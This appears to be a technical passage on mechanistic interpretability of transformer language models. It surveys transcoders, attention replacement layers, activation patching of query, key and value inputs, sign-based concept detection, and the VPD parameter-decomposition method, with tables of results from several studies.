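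In another test, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to preserve the whole model's output while each one read the stream vector from an ordinary run. Replacing all four MLP layers in this way raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats. When the same transcoders read a stream that contained the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5 nats. Transcoders trained one layer at a time raised it by less, 0.56 to 0.99 nats, when all four were used together. So an encoder vector can reflect the conditions of training as well as what the original layer reads.

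### Replacement layers for attention

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, tried to do for attention what transcoders do for MLP layers. They trained a layer with many more heads to reproduce the output of an existing attention layer, and added a penalty on each new head:

$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1.$$

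Here $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to be small when the rank is low. The exponent determines which computations the new layer should split into separate heads. Suppose every singular value is 1 and $\beta = 0.75$. Ten unrelated rules, such as making "mind" more likely after "keep … in", have a penalty of $(10 \times 10)^{0.75} \approx 32$ in a single head but only 10 in ten separate heads. An induction head that matches tokens along ten directions and copies along ten others also has a penalty of 32. It stays in one head because splitting it would require a head for each pair of matching and copying directions, for a total penalty of 100.

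Some of the new heads implemented individual rules, and others appeared to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and the layer was hard to train. Jermyn and colleagues think the approach could probably work, but they moved on to simpler experiments.

One of these, the multitoken transcoder, computes each feature's activation at the source position, moves it with a fixed combination of the original heads' attention weights, and writes the result at the destination. Jermyn and colleagues trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they allowed each feature to use only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that the model often splits the information it moves among several heads, so the OV circuit of a single head may not be a natural unit.

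They also tested whether features that describe the stream well also describe what heads move. In most settings, features from a sparse autoencoder did no better than features trained specifically to describe this movement, and sometimes they did much worse. They were also harder to interpret. The features found in the stream may therefore be a poor guide to what an OV circuit reads.

Multitoken transcoders use the original model's attention weights, so they can't show what the QK circuit reads. To study that, Jermyn and colleagues began training separate encoders for a head's queries and keys, with each query feature interacting with only one key feature. Kamath and colleagues use QK attributions to address the same problem for individual attention scores.

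### Changing one input of one component

Activation patching can also test a single input of one component if the researcher copies only that input from one run into another. An MLP layer has one input to patch, while a head has three that can be patched separately, because its query, key and value matrices each multiply the stream. The stream keeps its original value, so the change affects other components only through what the patched component writes.

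An induction head shows how the three inputs differ. In the text "Golden Gate … Golden", the head should attend from the second "Golden" to "Gate" and make the model more likely to predict "Gate" next. The table shows what the head should write if a researcher patches inputs from this text into three other texts.

| Text that receives the patch | No patch | Query input | Key inputs | Value inputs |
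|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Golden Gate … Silver" | nothing | "Gate" | nothing | nothing |
| "Silver Gate … Golden" | nothing | nothing | "Gate" | nothing |
| "Golden Hour … Golden" | "Hour" | "Hour" | "Hour" | "Gate" |

Kamath and colleagues did something similar in the "Aunt Sally" example, changing only the keys of certain heads. Such an experiment gives better evidence that a circuit uses a feature than inspecting weights can.

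Patching can still miss features that a component reads. In "Silver Gate … Bronze", patching either the query or the key alone would have no effect, because the two still wouldn't match. Other heads can also compensate for a change in one head. Patching the whole input doesn't show which of the many differences between two texts mattered. Patching a single direction may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Bushnaq and colleagues add that the researcher must choose what to replace an activation with, such as zero, an average or a value from another text.

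### Detecting concepts in keys, values and neurons

A researcher can also look for familiar concepts in the result of a component's reading, without changing what it reads. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, did this without training a probe. They ran each token in the vocabulary through the model separately, preceded only by a start-of-text marker, and recorded only the sign of each coordinate.

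They then took up to 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, with 50 example tokens each. If a coordinate is positive for a share $p^+$ of a concept's tokens and a share $p^-$ of all others, its score is

$$\frac{1 + |p^+ - p^-|}{2}.$$

A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal words and 20% of other tokens scores 0.85. The table gives the score of the best coordinate for each concept, averaged over concepts.

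| Model | Residual stream | Keys | Values | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.877 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.924 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.842 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.871 | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.883 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.876 | 0.895 | 0.925 |

In the keys, the values and the neurons, every concept scored higher than nearly all random lists of tokens, so all three retain information about what kind of word is present. The differences between their scores are harder to interpret. Using the best coordinate for each score favours the MLP layers, which have 2.4 to 5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The neuron scores were also measured after the gated nonlinearity, so they reflect what the layer has computed as well as what it has read. Each token appeared alone, so the test can't detect features that depend on context. The token embeddings by themselves were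 enough to detect almost all the concepts.

Location mattered more in another of the paper's experiments. Nalagatla and colleagues steered models towards a concept and needed to detect when it appeared in the generated text. A detector using the signs of the value vectors ranked a text with the concept above one without it 82% of the time, while one using the signs in the stream, at the layers where they steered, did little better than chance. The value matrix adds no information, since any linear reading of the values is also, apart from normalisation, a linear reading of the stream. The values did better because the detector treats each coordinate separately, and the value matrix can line up a feature with individual coordinates.

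### Splitting the weights into pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues go back to the weights, but use the model's behaviour to decide how to divide them. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition or VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece takes the dot product of its input with $V_c$ and writes the result along $U_c$, so $V_c$ is its reading direction. This is similar to the singular value decomposition, except that the reading directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. VPD could therefore find separate pieces for "cat" and "happy".

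A matrix has infinitely many such decompositions. VPD looks for one in which the model needs few pieces on any given token.

1. A second network reads the model's activations and gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token.
2. VPD multiplies each piece by $g + (1 - g)\,r$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
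3. VPD runs the model with these altered weights and compares its predictions with the original ones. It chooses some values of $r$ at random and others by a search for the values that do the most damage.
4. Training adjusts the pieces and the second network to keep the predictions close and the importances low. An extra penalty makes a piece that matters on half of all tokens cost more than two that each matter on a quarter.

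The second step is stricter than removing every unimportant piece. If two pieces write opposite vectors that cancel, removing both doesn't change the model's output but removing only one does, so VPD has to count both as important. This step also excludes a decomposition that has a separate piece for every text and works only when all the other pieces are off. Such a decomposition would reproduce the model's answers without showing how the model computes them.

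Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The model has a 768-dimensional residual stream, and each layer has 3,072 neurons and six attention heads of size 128. The method takes a lot of compute. Going by its stated dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

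Of the 38,912 available pieces, 9,972 remained live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. A token needs about 205 of them on average.

| Layer | Live pieces | Pieces needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

Bushnaq and colleagues examined the attention heads of layer 1 most closely. Of that layer's 848 pieces, 462 belong to its two MLP matrices.

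| Matrices in layer 1 | What they read | Live pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The stream at the query position | 15 |
| Key | The stream at each key position | 48 |
| Value | The stream at each attended position | 226 |
| Output | The averaged value vectors | 97 |
| MLP input and output | The stream and the neurons, respectively | 462 |

Many pieces have a recognisable role. One key piece responds to the word "it", and another to line breaks and the ends of texts. One value piece responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and another mostly to words about time, such as "December" and "2002".

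### Attention spread over several heads

VPD splits the combined query and key matrices of a layer, so one piece can supply several heads. In head $h$, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$s_{ij}^{h} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{c,\,c'} \big(V_{Q,c} \cdot x_i\big)\,\Big(U_{Q,c}^{h\,\top}\, R^{\,j-i}\, U_{K,c'}^{h}\Big)\,\big(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j\big).$$

The reading directions $V$ are the same for all heads, and only the vectors $U$ differ. With 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, each score in layer 1 has 720 terms.

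One head in this layer puts around 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would usually call it the previous-token head. Several other heads also attend strongly to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, which are needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. In several heads, the pair contributes most to the attention score at short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. Since both pieces are almost always needed, they probably supply a nearly constant query and key, and the rotary encoding then makes the score depend on distance.

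Several heads that attend to the same token might move different information from it. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the heads' matrices $W_{OV}^{\top}W_{OV}$, which depend only on which directions each OV circuit reads and how strongly. They gave more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. Their measure is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that read perpendicular subspaces. Two random heads of this size would score about 0.14 without the weighting.

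The heads' scores were close to those of random matrices or slightly lower. Reading different subspaces would be useful to the model, because together the heads could move more information about the previous token than fits into the 128 dimensions of one head. However, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Random heads already read largely different subspaces, so a score near the random level doesn't show that training separated the heads.

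Another query piece shows that a component can read a feature without using it. The piece responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and to related verbs such as "seems" and "remain". But it usually matters only when "it", "there" or a similar word came earlier, as in "it is" or "there seems". Two key pieces respond to those earlier words, and without such a word the query piece has little to match. The match is imprecise, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

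### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The loss rises as VPD scales down more of the pieces it rates as unimportant. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
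| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces needed for each token therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but not what it learned later in training.

The decomposition does much worse when a long search adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unimportant pieces to harm the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original predictions, which is 0 if nothing changes. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions were ruined.

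We should expect some failure of this kind under superposition. Each unused computation adds a little interference with a random sign, and most of it cancels. But a search that can switch off individual pieces can keep only the interference of one sign, as in the worst case behind Garg and colleagues' $k^2$ bound. To limit this, when Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the pieces, they make the search use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit the interference in a single text. They don't know how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs, but they suspect much more is achievable.

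The number of live pieces is fairly stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the available pieces from half to four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use by a stricter count. The directions that the pieces read vary more. In runs with different random seeds, the best-matching reading vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Two runs of VPD may therefore find roughly the same number of pieces, with some of them reading different directions.

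### What the counts say about each circuit

The six heads of layer 1 have 768 query dimensions in total, enough to read the whole stream. Only 15 query pieces are live, which suggests that, on ordinary text, 15 dot products at the query position are enough to approximate where these heads attend. The same heads have 226 value pieces, which suggests that their OV circuits move many more kinds of information than their QK circuits use to decide where to attend.

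But the numbers are counts of pieces that the model needs at different times. VPD would have trouble separating circuits that the model uses on every token, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, so these circuits may end up in the same piece. This matters most for the queries and keys of layer 1, where most of the attention scores involve a piece that is almost always needed. Some pieces also seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their reading is positive or negative. The queries could therefore read more than 15 things.

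The number of reading directions isn't a count of features either, because many features can share 48 directions in superposition, and one piece can respond to any feature whose vector partly lines up with its reading direction. The counts also come from one layer of one small model, and that layer has by far the fewest live pieces.

At least one of the MLP layer's 462 pieces belongs to the output matrix, so the input matrix has at most 461, although a matrix of its size could read all 768 dimensions of the stream. An even split would give the input matrix 231 pieces, almost the same number as the value matrix, so the totals don't show whether the MLP layer or the OV circuits read more of the stream.
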